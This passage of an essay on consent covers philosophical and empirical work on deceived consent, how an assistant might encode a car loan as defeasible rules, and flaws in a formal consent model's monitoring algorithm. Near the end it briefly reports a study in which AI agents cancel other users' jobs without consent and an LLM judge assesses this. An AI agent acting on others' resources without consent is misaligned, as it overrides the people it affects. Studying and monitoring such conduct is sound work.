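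They apply this to Miguel, who has advanced lung cancer and joins an early trial of a vaccine. His oncologist explains the risks. A week later she asks whether he is worried about them, and he replies, "I'm sure this is safe". If valid consent requires understanding the risks, Miguel's consent was invalid. On the minimal view it was apparently valid, because he knew he was letting her inject him with an experimental vaccine.

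Dougherty doubts even the requirement to know roughly what the act is, since a person can apparently consent to a surprise. Ben might say, "Close your eyes and hold out your hand," and Ana might happily do it. But Dougherty adds a requirement about how the receiver behaved. Suppose officials dig up hazardous waste, and a pedestrian takes a shortcut through the site and gets hurt. Whether the officials can defend themselves by pointing to her choice depends on whether they put her in a good enough position to make it, for example by publicising the danger. Dougherty calls duties like these facilitative duties and applies them to consent:

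1. The receiver has a duty to help the giver decide well, which includes telling her relevant facts and not threatening or drugging her.
2. The receiver breaches this duty.
3. The breach explains why the giver says yes.
4. The receiver therefore can't use her yes to justify what he does to her or her property.

If a physician doesn't mention that removing a patient's prostate will make him sterile, and the patient would have refused had he known, the physician can't rely on his signature. If knowing would not have changed the patient's decision, his consent passes this test, but the physician still wronged him by carelessly risking that sterility would matter to him.

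On Dougherty's account, disclosure isn't enough to make consent valid. The giver can be in too poor a position to decide even when the receiver has done everything possible to help, and consent that results from being in that position is also invalid. Dougherty's view is therefore between the other two. Whether Miguel's consent is valid depends on whether his mistake about the risks left him in too poor a position to decide, and whether he agreed because he was in that position.

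### Lies and ordinary judgement

In law, fraud usually cancels consent. A stranger who gets into a house by posing as a meter reader is trespassing. In an Iowa case that Sommers describes, *State v. Ramsey* (1989), a man asked a truck driver for a lift to a party, planning to attack the driver and steal his vehicle. The driver went willingly, but the court held that this was kidnapping because it made no difference whether the man had used force or deception.

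Sommers tested whether ordinary people share this view. American adults read short stories online in which one person lies about something the other has made a condition of agreeing. In *Single*, Ellen refuses to sleep with married men, and Frank falsely tells her he isn't married. Participants rated whether she consented on a scale from 0 ("Not at all") to 100 ("Very much").

| Lie | Participants | Average rating |
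|---|---|---|
| Frank tells Ellen that he isn't married | 100 | 77 |
| A surgeon tells a patient that his insurance will pay for ankle surgery | 97 | 67 |
| Police tell a man that they are looking for drugs, when they want his illegal guns | 58 | 82 |
| A seller tells buyers that a house has no termites | 48 | 73 |
| A man with HIV lies to his partner about it and infects her | 52 | 49 |

For *Single*, 32% of participants gave the maximum score and only 12% gave a rating below 50. For the ankle surgery, 66% gave a rating above 50. Participants disapproved of the lies, rating Frank's behaviour 85 out of 100 for wrongness, but still thought that Ellen had consented. Five of the stories gave similar results in a nationally representative sample.

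Participants might have meant only that the person had said yes. To check this, Sommers had 111 people read either a story about a married man's lie or one in which Kevin threatens to reveal Ann's embarrassing secret unless she sleeps with him. Ann agrees in both. The average consent rating was 76 for the lie and 31 for the threat, although people in a pilot study had judged the two about equally wrong. In another experiment, participants also saw less consent when Kevin had got Ann very drunk than when he had lied to her.

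Some lies did count against consent. When a man climbed into bed with his twin brother's girlfriend and pretended to be his brother, the average rating was only 26. Sommers explains this by distinguishing lies about what an act essentially is from lies about other things that matter to the person. Lawyers make a similar distinction between fraud in the factum, which concerns the act itself, and fraud in the inducement, which concerns the reasons for agreeing to it.

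A study with 604 participants compared lies about what will be done to a person with lies about the person's reason for agreeing. In one story, Brett volunteers for a medical examination in front of students because he wants to do something useful. In the first version, the professor promises to examine his abdomen but examines his ears instead. In the second, the professor promises that the students will learn something new, but they have already covered the material. Participants understood that Brett cared more about the teaching than about the body part, yet they saw less consent when the professor lied about the body part.

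"Many people count consent obtained by deception as consent" is a safer summary of the headline finding than "people think lies don't matter". When a surgeon lied about insurance and then operated on a patient's bunion while she was unconscious for another operation, the average consent rating was 42, below the middle of the scale but far above the 8 for a surgeon who ignored her refusal. When participants voted as jurors, 60% thought the lying surgeon had committed battery, compared with 69% for the surgeon who ignored her refusal, a difference that was not statistically significant.

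Later studies support parts of this account. Demaree-Cotton and Sommers suggest that people accept consent obtained by deception because a lie leaves the victim's ability to decide intact. In *Does It Matter What People Lie About?*, Jung, Krebs and Leszczyńska asked 832 German students and 885 people in Germany, Italy and the United States about lies in contract negotiations. Participants were generally more willing to call a lie immoral than to let the victim cancel the contract, and the gap depended on what the lie was about.

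An "essential" lie is hard to define, because calling a lie essential may be just another way of saying that it cancels consent. Sommers (2023), in *Commonsense Consent and Action Representation*, looks for an independent measure in the way people describe actions. One linguistic test, based on the word "by", predicted judgements of consent, but another, about what someone is "basically doing", didn't.

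### What people judge or what theorists defend

A designer who follows ordinary judgement will build an assistant that usually treats deceived consent as valid, while one who follows the main philosophical theories won't. Designers may adopt the ordinary view without meaning to, because language models seem to have absorbed it. In *The Generative Reasonable Person*, Arbel (2025) repeated a study of consent with language models in place of people. The models, like people, judged that lies about an act's essence damaged consent more than other important lies did. They were better at identifying which factors matter to people than at estimating how much each one matters.

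The ordinary view is worth knowing because jurors apply it, and because a person who thinks she consented may never complain about a fraud. But Sommers argues that the law shouldn't simply copy it, since popular moral views can be wrong. Her main objection is that the ordinary view applies one fixed standard to everyone. The point of consent is to let people decide for themselves what counts, yet under this view Brett can't make the teaching count, however much he cares about it.

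Philosophers disagree about when deception invalidates consent, and why. Dougherty once argued that a lie about any deal-breaker does. *Consent and deception* calls this troubling because some deception smooths ordinary social life. Bromwich and Millum, in *Lies, Control, and Consent*, reject Dougherty's explanation but agree that such lies invalidate consent to sex. They think the explanation confuses what the person giving consent must understand with what the person receiving it must disclose, and that the consent is invalid because the disclosure was deceptive.

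An assistant deciding whether to act should use the stricter standard and treat consent as invalid when the person agreed because of a lie. Ana's reasons for lending her car are her own business, and the assistant can nearly always ask whether the truth would have changed her answer. The ordinary view is more useful for predicting how a jury or Ben's friends would judge him afterwards. A record that marks consent "valid" should name the standard used.

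### Singh's criteria and what an agent can see

Singh gathers the requirements for consent into nine criteria and groups them using the philosopher Jürgen Habermas's idea that a communication can succeed or fail in three ways. Singh calls the three standards objective (whether the communication is true), subjective (whether it matches the speaker's beliefs and intentions) and practical (whether it is justified in its social setting). The last column below adds what Ben's assistant could observe.

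| Criterion | Requirement | Group | Could the assistant observe it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visibility | The consent is a communication | Objective | Yes, it has Ana's message |
| Free will | Nobody coerces the giver | Objective | Only if the threat appears in messages it can read |
| Capacity | The giver is mentally fit | Subjective | Only signs, such as confused replies |
| Cognition | She has the right beliefs and intentions | Subjective | Not directly, but it can ask what she means |
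| Attention | She is using her mental faculties | Subjective | Only signs, such as agreeing to a long document in two seconds |
| Truth | Her beliefs are true and complete | Subjective | Partly, if it knows what she believes and can check it |
| Statutes | She meets legal criteria such as age | Practical | Yes, with the right documents |
| Power | The receiver doesn't subjugate her | Practical | It can see that Ben is her manager, but not how she feels about it |
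| Honesty | The receiver doesn't mislead her | Practical | Often, by comparing what Ben tells her with what it knows about him |

Some of these criteria are stricter than they need to be. If Ana's beliefs had to be complete, nobody could consent, though elsewhere Singh requires only that her beliefs include the relevant facts. The attention criterion is also stricter than what participants required in the studies by Demaree-Cotton and Sommers.

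The difference between truth and honesty is still useful. If Ana wrongly remembers that Ben's car is in the garage, only the truth criterion fails, and Ben may have done nothing wrong. If Ben told her it was there, knowing it wasn't, the honesty criterion fails too. The assistant is unusually well placed to check honesty because it works for Ben and may know where his car is.

### Ben's lie as an exception

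The defects fit the notation for the car loan as exceptions to a rule that treats consent as valid:

```
v0:  AnaConsentsToBen                 ⇒   Valid
v1:  ¬Capable(Ana, loan, Friday)      ⇒  ¬Valid
v2:  BenThreatens, ThreatExplainsYes  ⇒  ¬Valid
v3:  BenLies, LieExplainsYes          ⇒  ¬Valid
v1 > v0     v2 > v0     v3 > v0

r2:  AnaConsentsToBen, Valid          ⇒P  BenTakesCar
```

This r2 replaces the earlier one, which required only that Ana consents. If the program can't conclude that her consent is valid, r2 doesn't apply and the standing prohibition does. Rules v2 and v3 include Dougherty's condition that the threat or lie explains the yes. (Standing has its own rule, k1.)

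Suppose Ben's assistant wrote to Ana on Friday, "Ben's car has broken down. Could he borrow yours?" Ben had told the assistant this, but his car works and he just doesn't want boxes scratching the seats. On Saturday morning, before Ben has left, the assistant sees a parking receipt showing that he drove his car last night.

| Time | What the assistant knows | Result under the rules | What it should do |
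|---|---|---|---|
| Friday 18:00 | Ana said yes | Valid | Plan the move |
| Saturday 07:50 | Ben lied, but Ana's reasons are unknown | Still valid | Hold the car and ask Ana |
| Saturday 08:05, if she answers, "I only agreed because he was stuck" | The lie explains her yes | Not valid | Keep the car locked |
| Saturday 08:05, if she answers, "I'd have said yes anyway, I owe him a favour" | The lie made no difference | Valid | Let Ben take it |

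At 07:50 the program can't yet prove that the lie explains Ana's yes, so v3 doesn't apply and her consent still counts as valid. The rules alone are a poor guide to action here, so the assistant also needs an instruction to ask the giver whenever it has found part of a defect but doesn't know the rest.

If Ana answers, "That's cheeky, but take it anyway," she gives new consent knowing the truth, but that doesn't make her earlier consent valid. If Ben had already driven off at seven and her yes had depended on the lie, he never had valid consent for that drive. If she had instead withdrawn her consent at 08:05, his permission would have ended only from then on.

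The theories disagree about the case where Ana agreed only because she thought Ben was stuck.

| View | Is Ana's consent valid? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Full understanding | Probably not | She is wrong about the alternatives, since Ben could use his own car |
| Minimal understanding, taken alone | Yes | She knows that she is letting Ben drive her car |
| Dougherty's facilitative duties | No | Ben breached a duty to her, and the breach explains her yes |
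| Singh's criteria | No | Ben misled her |
| Ordinary judgement | Probably yes | The lie concerns why he wants the car, not what he will do with it |

Millum and Bromwich don't have to accept the answer in the second row, because they treat deceptive disclosure as a separate problem. The last row is a prediction based on Sommers's results, which didn't include a case about a borrowed car.

Silence is harder to judge than a lie. If Ben had never mentioned his own car, Ana might still have assumed that he didn't have one. He would have wronged her only if he had a duty to tell her, and friends who borrow things probably don't have to list every alternative they have. All the deceivers in Sommers's first set of stories told outright lies, so the results don't show what people think about keeping quiet.

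### Who has to show the defect

Rule v0 puts the burden of proof on whoever claims the consent is invalid. Courts have done the same. Sommers quotes an 1889 Maryland decision under which a court presumes that a patient who voluntarily submitted to an operation consented to it, unless she was the victim of fraud. Without a presumption like this, Ana would have to prove that she was sober, free and well informed every time she lent someone a pen.

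The opposite arrangement makes capacity a condition that someone has to show in advance:

```
s1:  Consents(patient, surgeon), ShownCapable(patient, operation)  ⇒  Valid
```

Rule s1 suits operations and other acts that would do serious, lasting harm without valid consent. For ordinary loans like the car, a program could use v0 and switch to something like s1 if it detected signs of trouble, such as a message from Ana that made no sense.

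The duty to prevent a defect can fall on someone other than the person who must prove it afterwards. Some of Sommers's participants blamed the victims, including one who thought the ankle patient should have asked his insurer himself. But Ana has no easy way to find out whether Ben's car works, while Ben already knows. The judge Richard Posner similarly argues that, in fraud generally, not lying costs less than protecting oneself against liars. So the assistant should check what it tells Ana on Ben's behalf, as far as it can, before sending it.

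Ana can end the loan without proving anything, so it hardly matters who has the burden of proof for the rest of Saturday. It does matter for what Ben has already done. Ana's own account of why she agreed is usually the best evidence about that period, but it isn't conclusive, because she might have agreed for other reasons and now regret the loan. The program should keep her account with the original messages and leave a serious dispute to people.

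| Field | Car loan |
|---|---|
| Validity | Presumed. No sign of incapacity or threats. What Ben told Ana about his own car: not checked |

### Acts that consent can't make permissible

Some acts stay forbidden even when a capable, free and well-informed adult agrees to them. In *Commonwealth v. Appleby* (1980), the highest court in Massachusetts upheld a man's conviction for hitting another man with a riding crop, and held that nobody can consent to assault and battery with a dangerous weapon. The court kept this rule in *Commonwealth v. Carey* (2012), where a man had strangled a woman with a necktie and argued that she had agreed to it.

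A program can represent such a limit in two ways. The first is to treat the person as having no power to consent to the act, so that her yes changes nothing. Singh's term for this kind of power is "consentability", which covers the kinds of consent that a system allows its participants to give. The second is to let her yes release the other person from his duty to her, and store the legal prohibition as a separate duty that she can't waive. Burning a great painting with its owner's permission is an example of the second.

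The two designs forbid the same acts but differ on who has a complaint. If the woman in a case like *Carey* really had agreed, the man would have broken the law under both designs but wronged her only under the first. The court's rule that consent is no defence to the crime fits either design. The first seems right for slavery, since a person who agrees to become someone's property surely keeps her claim to be free. Ordinary intuition may be less firm. Demaree-Cotton and Sommers mention an earlier study in which people saw someone as "somewhat 'owned'" if he had consented to it.

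Traffic law fits the second design well. Suppose Ben has drunk four beers by Saturday evening and Ana writes, "You'll be fine, drive it back." She has extended the loan to driving after drinking, which it didn't cover before, and Ben may no longer wrong her by driving. But he would still be breaking a law that protects everyone else on the road, so the assistant should store her message and keep the car locked.

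## A model of consent for software agents, worked through

*Model and Mechanisms of Consent for Responsible Autonomy* (Apeiron, Dell'Anna and colleagues, 2025) proposed a model of consent that software agents could use, three years after Singh called for one. It defines consent formally, describes the states consent passes through, and gives four algorithms for requesting and monitoring it. Much of Ana's loan fits the model, and one of the paper's examples is someone who borrows a car to move house. But the monitoring algorithm marks some lawful acts as violations, and it misses the violation in the paper's main example.

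### The definition and four requirements

Apeiron and colleagues define consent as an action that removes the "normative consequences" of infringing a social norm, where the norm protects someone's sovereignty and the infringement is purposeful and conditional. A person's sovereignty covers her body, belongings and knowledge. Read literally, this definition means that Ben still infringes Ana's right when he takes the car and only escapes the consequences, which sounds more like an excuse than a permission. In their algorithms, however, the act is no longer prohibited once a consent is active, which better describes what Ana did.

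They adopt the hybrid theory, on which consent takes both a mental and an outward act, and set four requirements for a model:

1. **Behaviour.** Giving consent takes an outward act, and so does changing or withdrawing it. The example is the suitcase that a traveller has abandoned only in her mind.
2. **Uniqueness.** A consent is for a particular agent, action, goal and set of norms, and changing any of these makes a new consent. A shop violates this if it uses a customer's browsing to infer that she is pregnant and recommends baby products before she has asked for them.
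3. **Feasibility.** The receiver must be able to achieve the stated goal while keeping to the agreed norms.
4. **Temporality.** However much time passes, a consent lasts until some action changes or ends it, as when a parent lends out a car and falls asleep.

The feasibility requirement is the most doubtful. Apeiron and colleagues illustrate it with an owner who lets a friend ride a motorcycle she knows is broken. They cite Manson, but the motorcycle in *Permissive consent* turns out to work. Manson's verdict on that case suggests that consent can be effective even when the giver thinks the act is impossible.

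Even if the motorcycle really were broken, the owner's consent wouldn't be void, because it would still let the boss sit on the motorcycle and try to start it. In the model, a consent with an unreachable goal can become active, though it can never count as honoured. An assistant could use this as a warning that Ben's plan won't work.

### What the model stores

The model represents a consent as a tuple, ⟨G, R, N, g, t⟩. G is the giver, R the receiver, N the set of norms they have agreed on, g the receiver's stated goal, and t the action that needs consent. An action is a pair, ⟨p, r⟩, where p is its effect and r is the resource it uses or affects. For example, taking the car is written as ⟨CarTaken, car⟩.

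When the receiver has asked for consent, N must include at least one authorisation and one commitment:

```
Authorisation:  AU = ⟨G, R, c, ⟨p, r⟩⟩     G authorises R to do ⟨p, r⟩ while c holds
Commitment:     CO = ⟨R, G, p, g⟩          R commits to G to bring about g once p holds
```

The condition c has two parts, one that makes the authorisation active and one that makes it expire. In symbols, c = c_det ∧ ¬c_exp. It is a guard on each act, like the one in h2 for clear roads. Ana's loan looks like this:

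```
Consent = ⟨Ana, Ben, {AU, CO, CO2}, BoxesMoved, ⟨CarTaken, car⟩⟩
AU      = ⟨Ana, Ben, SaturdayBegun ∧ ¬SaturdayOver, ⟨CarTaken, car⟩⟩
CO      = ⟨Ben, Ana, CarTaken, BoxesMoved⟩
CO2     = ⟨Ben, Ana, CarReturned, TankFull⟩
```

N can also hold prohibitions. In the paper's car example, the owner forbids the borrower to park in front of his current house, because he may live in a dangerous neighbourhood.

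A separate set, L, holds the norms of the whole system, including the standing prohibitions on using other people's things. When a consent becomes active, the program adds that consent's norms to L. If two norms conflict, the more recent one takes precedence. Ana's consent therefore overrides the prohibition on taking her car, as r2 defeats r1, but a general ban issued on Friday night would also override the specific permission she gave that afternoon.

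The consent is always in one of seven states.

| State | When a consent enters it | Can it change later? |
|---|---|---|
| Negotiating | The parties start to discuss the norms | Yes |
| Deferred | They fail to agree | No |
| Active | They agree, or the giver consents without being asked | Yes |
| Unrealised | The authorisation expires before the receiver has acted | No |
| Honoured | The receiver has fulfilled every norm in N and achieved the stated goal | No |
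| Violated | Someone breaches at least one norm in N | No |
| Renegotiate | Either party withdraws | No |

Two of the names are misleading. "Deferred" means the negotiation has failed, and "Renegotiate" means the consent has ended, although the parties may agree on a new one.

### The four algorithms

Algorithm 1 works out whose consent an agent needs. It finds the owner of the resource. If the agent is the owner, or if L contains the owner's authorisation for this action, the agent needs nobody's consent. Otherwise the algorithm returns the owner's name.

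The agent uses Algorithm 2 to ask for consent. The algorithm creates a consent in the state Negotiating, with no norms, and the agent tells the owner its goal. If they agree, the algorithm stores the norms and the goal, which may have changed during the discussion, and sets the state to Active. If they don't, it sets the state to Deferred. The negotiation can take any form, from a web page to a conversation.

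**Algorithm 3** first runs Algorithm 1. If the agent needs someone's consent, it chooses a goal to state and runs Algorithm 2. If the consent becomes active, it updates L and returns "true". If not, it returns "false".

**Algorithm 4** monitors active consents. For each one it runs up to four tests in order and stops at the first that succeeds:

```
1. Has the authorisation expired before the act took place?  →  Unrealised
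2. Has someone violated a norm in N?                         →  Violated
3. Has the receiver fulfilled every norm in N?               →  Honoured
4. Has someone stated a withdrawal?                          →  Renegotiate
```

Even the first three algorithms need to be used with care. Algorithm 3 returns "true" as soon as Ana agrees on Friday, without checking whether Saturday has begun, because it has no access to the current state of the world. A program that treated "true" as permission to act immediately would let Ben drive off on Friday night. The program should check c just before he acts.

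Algorithm 1 also ignores goals. It searches for an authorisation from Ana that lets Ben take the car, and finds the same one whether he wants to move boxes or go to the beach. This conflicts with the uniqueness requirement, which ties a consent to its goal. The smallest fix is to pass the goal to Algorithm 1 and require the consent to match both the action and the goal.

A smaller slip is that the definition puts the giver first in the tuple, but Algorithms 2 and 4 put the receiver first. A program that mixed the two orders would record Ben as lending the car to Ana.

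### Facebook's tag suggestions

The main example is Case 122 in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of harms and near misses involving AI. Facebook's early Tag Suggestions feature scanned users' photographs and suggested who was in them. It allegedly also stored biometric data without consent, in violation of the Illinois Biometric Information Privacy Act.

The model has two agents, Facebook and a user. The user owns a photograph and an account. Because Facebook owns neither, L prohibits it from scanning the photograph, storing biometric data from it, or deleting the account. The user then gives this consent:

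```
Consent = ⟨User, Facebook, {AU, CO}, suggestTag, ⟨scannedPhoto, photo⟩⟩
AU      = ⟨User, Facebook, uploadedPhoto ∧ ¬deletedAccount, ⟨scannedPhoto, photo⟩⟩
CO      = ⟨Facebook, User, scannedPhoto, suggestTag⟩
```

Facebook may scan the photograph once the user has uploaded it, until she deletes her account, and it commits to suggesting a tag after the scan. The violation follows in four steps:

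1. The photograph belongs to the user, so L prohibits Facebook from storing biometric data from it.
2. The only authorisation in N is for scanning.
3. Nothing in N amends the prohibition on storing, so it remains in force.
4. Facebook stores the data and breaches that prohibition.

This result is correct, and so is the reasoning behind it. Scanning and storing are different acts, and consent to one does not cover the other, even if both happen at the same time on the same server.

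Facebook's agent could have avoided the breach by running Algorithm 3 before it stored anything. The algorithm would have found that the user owned the photograph and had not authorised storage, so the agent would have had to ask. Apeiron and colleagues describe two possible outcomes if Facebook asks to scan the photograph for tags and biometric data, and the user agrees only to the tags. If Facebook accepts this limit, the consent becomes active with the narrower goal of suggesting a tag without collecting biometric data. If Facebook insists on the biometric data, the consent is Deferred and Facebook may not scan the photograph at all.

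### Running the monitor on five histories

Algorithm 4 has to work without the agent's cooperation because it is meant to determine afterwards what happened to a consent. The table shows its results for five versions of the Facebook case. In each, the user has uploaded the photograph and Algorithm 4 runs once, after the last event listed.

| Events, in order | Algorithm 4 | Correct result |
|---|---|---|
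| Scan | Violated | Still active |
| Scan, user withdraws | Violated | Withdrawn, no breach |
| Scan, tag, user deletes account | Violated | Honoured |
| User deletes account, scan, tag | Violated | Violated |
| Scan, tag, storage of biometric data | Honoured | Consent honoured, but a breach of L |

The last row is the case the model was designed to capture. Facebook breached a prohibition in L, but Algorithm 4 checks only the norms in N. Facebook scanned the photograph as authorised and suggested a tag, so the algorithm finds every norm in N fulfilled and returns Honoured. The narrower goal is clearly meant to rule out storage, but it doesn't change the result. The commitment still mentions only the tag, and storing the data makes "storedBioData" true, while the term in the goal is "collectBioData".

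The model allows the parties to fix this case by adding a prohibition on storage to N, but this approach would catch only the misuses they anticipated. The better fix is a separate check that compares L with everything Facebook does to the user's property. The program could then report both that Facebook kept the terms of the consent and that it did something else without consent.

### A commitment without a deadline

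In the first row, Facebook has done nothing wrong. It has scanned the photograph and is about to suggest a tag. But the model treats a commitment as violated if its trigger (here, the scan) holds and the promised result (the tag) doesn't. Between the scan and the tag, Algorithm 4 therefore returns Violated. Because the algorithm examines only active consents, this one stays in the state Violated even if the tag arrives a second later.

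The car loan example fails even sooner. Ben takes the car at nine, and at 09:01 he has violated his commitment to move his boxes because they are still in the hall.

The model can't distinguish "not yet" from "never". The lecture slides *Social Computing and Decentralized AI* (Singh, 2024) define commitments more carefully. In them, a buyer who has received the goods and committed to pay violates the commitment only by never paying. A monitor can't observe that a buyer will never pay, so it needs a deadline.

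Chopra and Singh (2016), in *Custard*, provide one. Custard is a language for norms that a compiler turns into database queries. In its main example, a patient keeps health data such as blood pressure readings with an online "health vault" and can allow other parties, such as a health coach, to see them. The vault provider commits to authorising each such party within a day, unless the patient revokes the permission. A commitment to suggest a tag could take the same form:

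```
commitment  TagCom  Facebook to User
create      ConsentGiven
detach      ScannedPhoto except Withdrawn
discharge   SuggestedTag [0, ScannedPhoto + 1]
```

The second line creates the commitment, the third defines what makes it binding, and the last gives Facebook one day after the scan to fulfil it. So the smallest repair is to add a deadline to CO and count a commitment as violated only if the deadline passes without the result.

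### Withdrawal comes last

In the second row of the table, the user withdraws consent after the scan and before the tag. Algorithm 4 tests for violations before it tests for withdrawal, so it finds the missing tag and returns Violated without checking for withdrawal. This records a violation against Facebook for not adding the tag, even though the user had just withdrawn consent.

The effect on L could be more serious. Apeiron and colleagues say that the program removes a consent's norms from L when someone revokes that consent, but they don't specify what happens to the norms after a violation. If the authorisation stayed in L, Algorithm 1 would keep finding it, and Facebook could scan the photograph again after the user had withdrawn consent.

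Moving the withdrawal test to the top would create the opposite problem. If Facebook missed its deadline and the user withdrew an hour later, the algorithm would return Renegotiate and fail to report the violation. A single state can't represent both facts, so the program should run the withdrawal test separately. A withdrawal should always end the authorisation, whatever the other tests return.

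The program must also determine which commitments end when consent is withdrawn. The user who withdraws no longer wants a tag, but Ana still wants her petrol when she asks for her car back early. Each commitment therefore needs a mark that shows whether withdrawal ends it.

### Before or after the account was deleted

The third and fourth rows contain the same events in a different order. In one, Facebook scans the photograph while the user still has an account. In the other, it does so after she has deleted her account, when the authorisation has expired. Algorithm 4 can't distinguish the two cases because it checks only what is true now. In both, the user has uploaded a photograph and deleted her account, and Facebook has scanned the photograph and suggested a tag.

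Apeiron and colleagues correctly describe the violation as acting *after* the authorisation has expired, but their formula tests only whether it has expired by the time of the check. The same problem would arise for Ben if Algorithm 4 first ran on Sunday. He would count as a violator even if he had returned the car at six on Saturday, because he took the car and Saturday is over.

Running the algorithm more often doesn't solve this on its own. If it runs after every event in the third row, it returns Violated straight after the scan because the tag is missing. If it runs only at the end, it returns Violated because the account is gone. It gets the right answer only if its first run falls between the tagging and the deletion.

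With deadlines added, frequent checks would give the right result for the third row but not the fourth. The algorithm would return Unrealised when the user deleted her account and then stop checking, so it would miss the unlawful scan that followed.

The paper's example of unrequested consent has the same weakness. A user whose account has been hacked tells Facebook it may delete the account. Suppose this permission expires once the account is gone, which seems to be the intention. When Facebook deletes the account, the authorised act and the expiry happen together, so the deletion counts as a violation under the formula.

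The program can fix this by storing when each event happened and comparing the times. The event calculus does this, and so does Custard, where every event has a timestamp and no later event can erase it. Chopra and Singh prove that once one of their queries reports a violation, that query also reports it at every later time. Timestamps would also let the program record both when Ana sent her message and when Ben received it, which a single "withdrawal stated" entry can't do.

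The repair doesn't require new technology. *Azorus* (Chopra, Baldoni and colleagues, 2025), presented at the same conference as the consent model, combines an existing programming language for agents with commitments that a program checks through queries.

### Does Ben owe Ana a successful move?

Deadlines make the commitment to the stated goal workable, but they don't explain why the receiver should owe it to anyone to achieve that goal. Suppose the landlord never arrives with the keys. Ben drives home with his boxes, fills the tank and returns the car at five. By midnight he has violated CO, because the boxes are still in the old flat. Ana surely has no complaint, because she gave him permission to use her car for a move, and it was up to him whether to move.

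Apeiron and colleagues say they require a commitment because it encourages receivers to state their goals. This is a good aim, but a receiver can state a goal without promising to achieve it. For Ana, the purpose *limits* what Ben may do with the car. The model can already express such a limit, since they note that N may include a prohibition on using the resource for any other goal. Checking compliance would need something like the planning test from Tschantz and colleagues.

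Sometimes the giver does want the receiver to achieve the goal. If Ana had lent Ben the car so that he could drive her mother to the hospital, he would be obliged to make the trip. The smallest fix is to make the commitment optional, as it already is for consent that nobody asked for, and to use the prohibition by default instead. "Honoured" would then mean that the receiver has finished using the resource and has breached nothing. Without that change, the loan could count as honoured as soon as Ben took the car, and the monitor would ignore everything he did afterwards.

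The stated goal can also be false, because Algorithm 3 is designed to let an agent state a goal other than its real one. Apeiron and colleagues say that the model helps to identify insincerity and deception, but Algorithm 4 can detect them only when the agent fails to do what it said. If Facebook wanted the biometric data but told the user that it wanted to suggest tags, it would pass the check as long as it suggested one tag.

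The model also does not check whether a threat or a lie produced the agreement. If Ben threatens Ana until she says yes, the negotiation succeeds and the consent becomes active. The program could use Singh's criteria as conditions for success, as far as it can observe whether they are met.

### Why can the receiver revoke?

The model treats consent as an agreement that lasts only while both parties agree to it, so Facebook has the same power to revoke it as the user. But Ana gives permission on her own, and Ben can't revoke it in the same sense. If he tells her on Friday that he won't need the car, then finds on Saturday morning that he does, it would be polite to ask again, but it isn't obvious that he must.

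The larger problem is that N contains Ben's commitments as well as his permission. Suppose he takes the car, drives it all day and then withdraws at six. The model moves the consent to Renegotiate and removes its norms from L, including his duty to fill the tank, so Ben can release himself from what he owes Ana.

The fix is to record who withdrew and limit what each party can remove. Ana can end the permission and release Ben from his duties. Ben can give up the permission, but his duties remain until he fulfils them or Ana releases him.

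In Custard, Chopra and Singh treat an authorisation as a privilege of the party who receives it. In principle, the one who could violate it is the giver, such as a vault provider who gives the coach permission to see the data and then blocks access, though they go on to assume that technical controls make this impossible. For Apeiron and colleagues, the receiver violates the authorisation by acting outside it. But it is odd to speak of violating a permission. When Ben drives on Sunday, he breaches the prohibition that existed before Ana made a temporary exception to it.

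This makes the repaired monitor simpler, because one comparison with L can replace the test for violated authorisations:

```
When R does t to G's resource at time s, for goal g:
    unless G's authorisation covers R, t and g at s, record a breach of L

When a commitment's deadline arrives:
    unless R has kept it or G has released R, record a breach of N

When G withdraws at time w:
    end the authorisation from w
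    release R from each commitment marked "ends on withdrawal"
```

The order of these rules doesn't matter, because each records its own result and none stops the others from running. The first rule covers the late scan, the stored biometric data and Ben's trip to the beach.

### What the authors leave for later

The model assumes that every resource has exactly one owner. For Ana and Carla's car, Algorithm 1 would return only one of the two owners, and if it returned Ana, Ben's assistant would never ask Carla. The algorithm should return every owner, and the program should then apply whichever rule for joint consent the owners use. Apeiron and colleagues leave group ownership to future work. They also say the main limitations are that they ran no user studies and did not integrate the model into a real multi-agent system. Their evidence so far is nine short use cases, all based on the Facebook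 example, so nobody has tested whether the model matches what people expect.

*Responsible Autonomy for Hybrid Intelligence* (Apeiron, 2025), a plan for doctoral research, describes how to fill some of these gaps. One study would compare the model's results with the outcomes that people expect. A simulation would measure how well pairs of agents detect violations when both use the new model, when both use an existing one, and when one agent uses each. The plan also covers consent from several people, such as those in a group photograph, and degrees of severity for violations. It includes a hard case in which an AI agent lends one person's car to another under strict conditions, and circumstances then make those conditions impossible to meet.

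As of July 2026, the publication list on Utrecht University's *A.S. (Anastasia) Apeiron* page had nothing newer than 2025, so it does not include the results of these studies. Other researchers represent consent differently. For example, the tuple in *Consent Chain Degradation in Embodied Multi-Agent Systems* has no commitments and no stated goal.

*Worse Together* (2026), a study of AI agents that work in teams for different users, does not use a formal model of consent. When one agent cancels another user's job or cuts that job's workers to zero, a language model, Claude Sonnet 5, reads the conversations and the action log and decides whether the job's owner consented. The model is instructed to count a general plan as consent only if the owner agreed to it and the plan specifically covers the action, and not to accept the acting agent's own reasoning as evidence.

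This judge can interpret a vague message, which none of the four algorithms can do, but its categories are looser. If the agent acted first and told the owner afterwards, the judge gives the act a separate label and doesn't count it as a takeover, even though the owner had not consented at the time.

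## What existing languages for recording consent can express

Ben's assistant could store Ana's consent in a format of its own, but then neither Carla's assistant nor the car's lock could read it. Several organisations already publish shared formats for permissions and consents. The complete record of the car loan is a good test of them. This is how it stands on Friday evening, before anyone has withdrawn anything:

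| Field | Car loan |
|---|---|
| Consent-giver | Ana |
| Consent-receiver | Ben |
| Act | Take the car |
| Act of consent | Ana: yes (evidence: her message to Ben's assistant). Carla: unknown (no evidence) |
| Scope | Ordinary driving, with the acts that are normally part of it (hierarchy of acts, version 1) |
| Conditions | None stated |
| Duties | Once Ben has taken the car, return it with a full tank by the end of Saturday |
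| Purpose | Moving Ben's boxes, including the drives needed to refuel and return the car |
| Time | Saturday, from 00:00 to 24:00 local time |
| Withdrawal | Ana can withdraw at any time, by any message. None so far |
| Standing | Ana for her own claim as joint owner, Carla for hers |
| Validity | Presumed. What Ben told Ana about his own car: not checked |
| Delegation | Helpers: allowed. Other drivers: unknown. Power to consent: none given |

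Most of these formats are for data, so a fair assessment also needs an example about data. Nadia lets her hospital share her blood tests with a university group for a diabetes study until the end of 2027. She excludes her HIV test, and the group must delete its copies within a month of the study's end.

### ODRL and the full tank

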